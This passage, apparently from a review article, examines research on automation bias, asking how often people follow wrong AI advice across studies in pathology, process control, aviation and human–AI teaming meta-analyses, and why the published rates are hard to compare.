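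Extra checking can improve people's decisions only if it helps them tell the AI's right advice from its wrong advice. If it just made them more sceptical of all advice, they would follow less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice, which is more common.

Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answer. Berger and colleagues found that these explanations did not clearly improve how well people distinguished right advice from wrong overall. In the ten main datasets, some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its confidence or a probability. The tasks and participants also differed between these datasets, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the form of the advice.

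Berger and colleagues suggest asking a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, to settle disagreements between the AI and the first person. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. By the same arithmetic, however, it would give the right answer in about 21 of the 34 disagreements, no more than always siding with the AI. Its advantage over always siding with the AI is that a human still has the final say.

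### Experts on realistic tasks

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests that researchers' choice of participants and tasks may explain much of the disagreement about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The latter four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the studies that found the bias gave crowdworkers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their usual work. Ziadeh and Knoche describe the evidence from three more studies, which tested experts on realistic tasks, as much weaker.

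Crowdworkers earn more by finishing more tasks, so they have a reason to hurry. A radiologist with a real patient has stronger reasons to be careful. If the survey is right, an experiment in which crowdworkers accept yes/no advice while professionals revise a draft may mostly show a difference between the two groups.

The survey is weak evidence, however. Its groups of five, two and three studies add up to ten, not nine. Counting studies also gives a small experiment that found nothing the same weight as a large one that found a strong effect. Expertise and realism usually went together, so the survey can't show which mattered. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did a familiar kind of task, though with no real patients at stake, and still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

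### Why rates from different studies do not line up

At first glance, published rates seem to support the hypothesis, because people appear far more careful with an estimate than with a diagnosis. In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, where the AI gave an estimate, about 7% of assessments were accepted negative consultations. In Manzey and colleagues' process-control study, between 36% and 50% of students followed a wrong diagnosis, depending on the version of the aid.

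But the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the 36% to 50% is a share of users who all faced the same wrong diagnosis. The table shows several results both ways, as far as the data allow.

| Experiment | Followed wrong advice, as a share of all cases | As a share of cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flight task (Skitka) | 3.9% | 65% |
| Process control (Manzey and colleagues) | 2.3% | 43% |
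| Tumour-cell estimates (Rosbach and colleagues) | 6.8% | Perhaps 14–45% |
| Aircraft, public (Kahn and colleagues) | 9.0% | 18% |
| Aircraft, cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 3.9% | 8% |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 2.6% | 11% |

The process-control study has the lowest rate as a share of all cases and the second-highest measured rate in the other column. Its aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one, so even if every student had followed the wrong diagnosis, that would have been only about 5% of all cases. In the aircraft experiment, about half of the advice was wrong, so people could have followed wrong advice in up to about half of all cases.

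The range for the pathology study depends on how many of the 20 images the AI placed on the wrong side of the 25% cut-off. The 28 participants accepted 38 negative consultations. That is 14% (38 out of 280) if the AI misplaced ten images, but 45% (38 out of 84) if it misplaced only three, which is slightly higher than in the process-control study. The estimate's apparent advantage could therefore shrink or disappear.

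Even the right-hand column measures different things in different rows. A case counts as an accepted negative consultation only if the person's first judgement was correct, but people in the flight and process-control tasks gave no first judgement. Berger and colleagues' rate rises from 11% to 20% when limited to cases where the person's own judgement was right.

The pathology figure also leaves out harmful revisions that do not cross the cut-off, such as a move from 30% to 45% when the true share of tumour cells is 28%.

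The two studies also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with how people count errors:

| | Tumour-cell estimates | Process control |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly experienced pathologists | Engineering students |
| First judgement made alone | Yes, two weeks earlier | No |
| Evidence | An image that takes skill to read | Accurate readings that users had to open |
| Other demands | A 10-second limit on half the images | Two other tasks at the same time |
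| Aid's errors | Substantially off on about half the images | One wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones |
| Stakes | No patient depended on the answers | A simulated space capsule |
| Scoring | Whether an estimate crossed a cut-off | Whether the user followed the diagnosis |

Any of these differences could change how often people follow wrong advice. For instance, pathologists who have already made their own estimate can compare it with the AI's number, and they could still do so if the AI had given a yes/no answer. Students who see the diagnosis first have no judgment of their own to compare it with.

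### Making decisions and creating content

A meta-analysis, which combines results from many experiments, can average out some of these differences. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) comb

ines 370 results from 106 experiments. It compares how well people did when working with AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better. It measures the gap using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A negative value means that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

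| Tasks | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). That difference fits the hypothesis, because text and other created content can usually be partly right, while a choice between set options is usually either right or wrong.

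The support is only indirect, because Vaccaro and colleagues measured the quality of the final answers, not whether anyone checked the AI's output. Someone who sends an excellent AI draft without reading it would raise the average for creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead that the difference arises because creating content often combines a human's ideas or knowledge with routine work that AI does well.

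The two kinds of task also do not match the two kinds of aid. In all five conditions of the loan trial, specialists chose whether to approve or deny a loan, so their task was a decision task by Vaccaro and colleagues' definition, even when the AI gave a probability.

Another possible explanation is who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone were better than the AI, working together improved on both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, working together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment found both patterns with the same design:

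| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If the AI was further ahead of people on decision tasks than on creation tasks, that alone could make decision tasks look worse.

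Newer evidence makes this explanation more plausible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and checked samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally on creation tasks.

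In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this analysis was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Writing one part while the AI drafts another is also a different task from checking everything the AI has written, so better results from dividing the work would not show that people had become better at checking.
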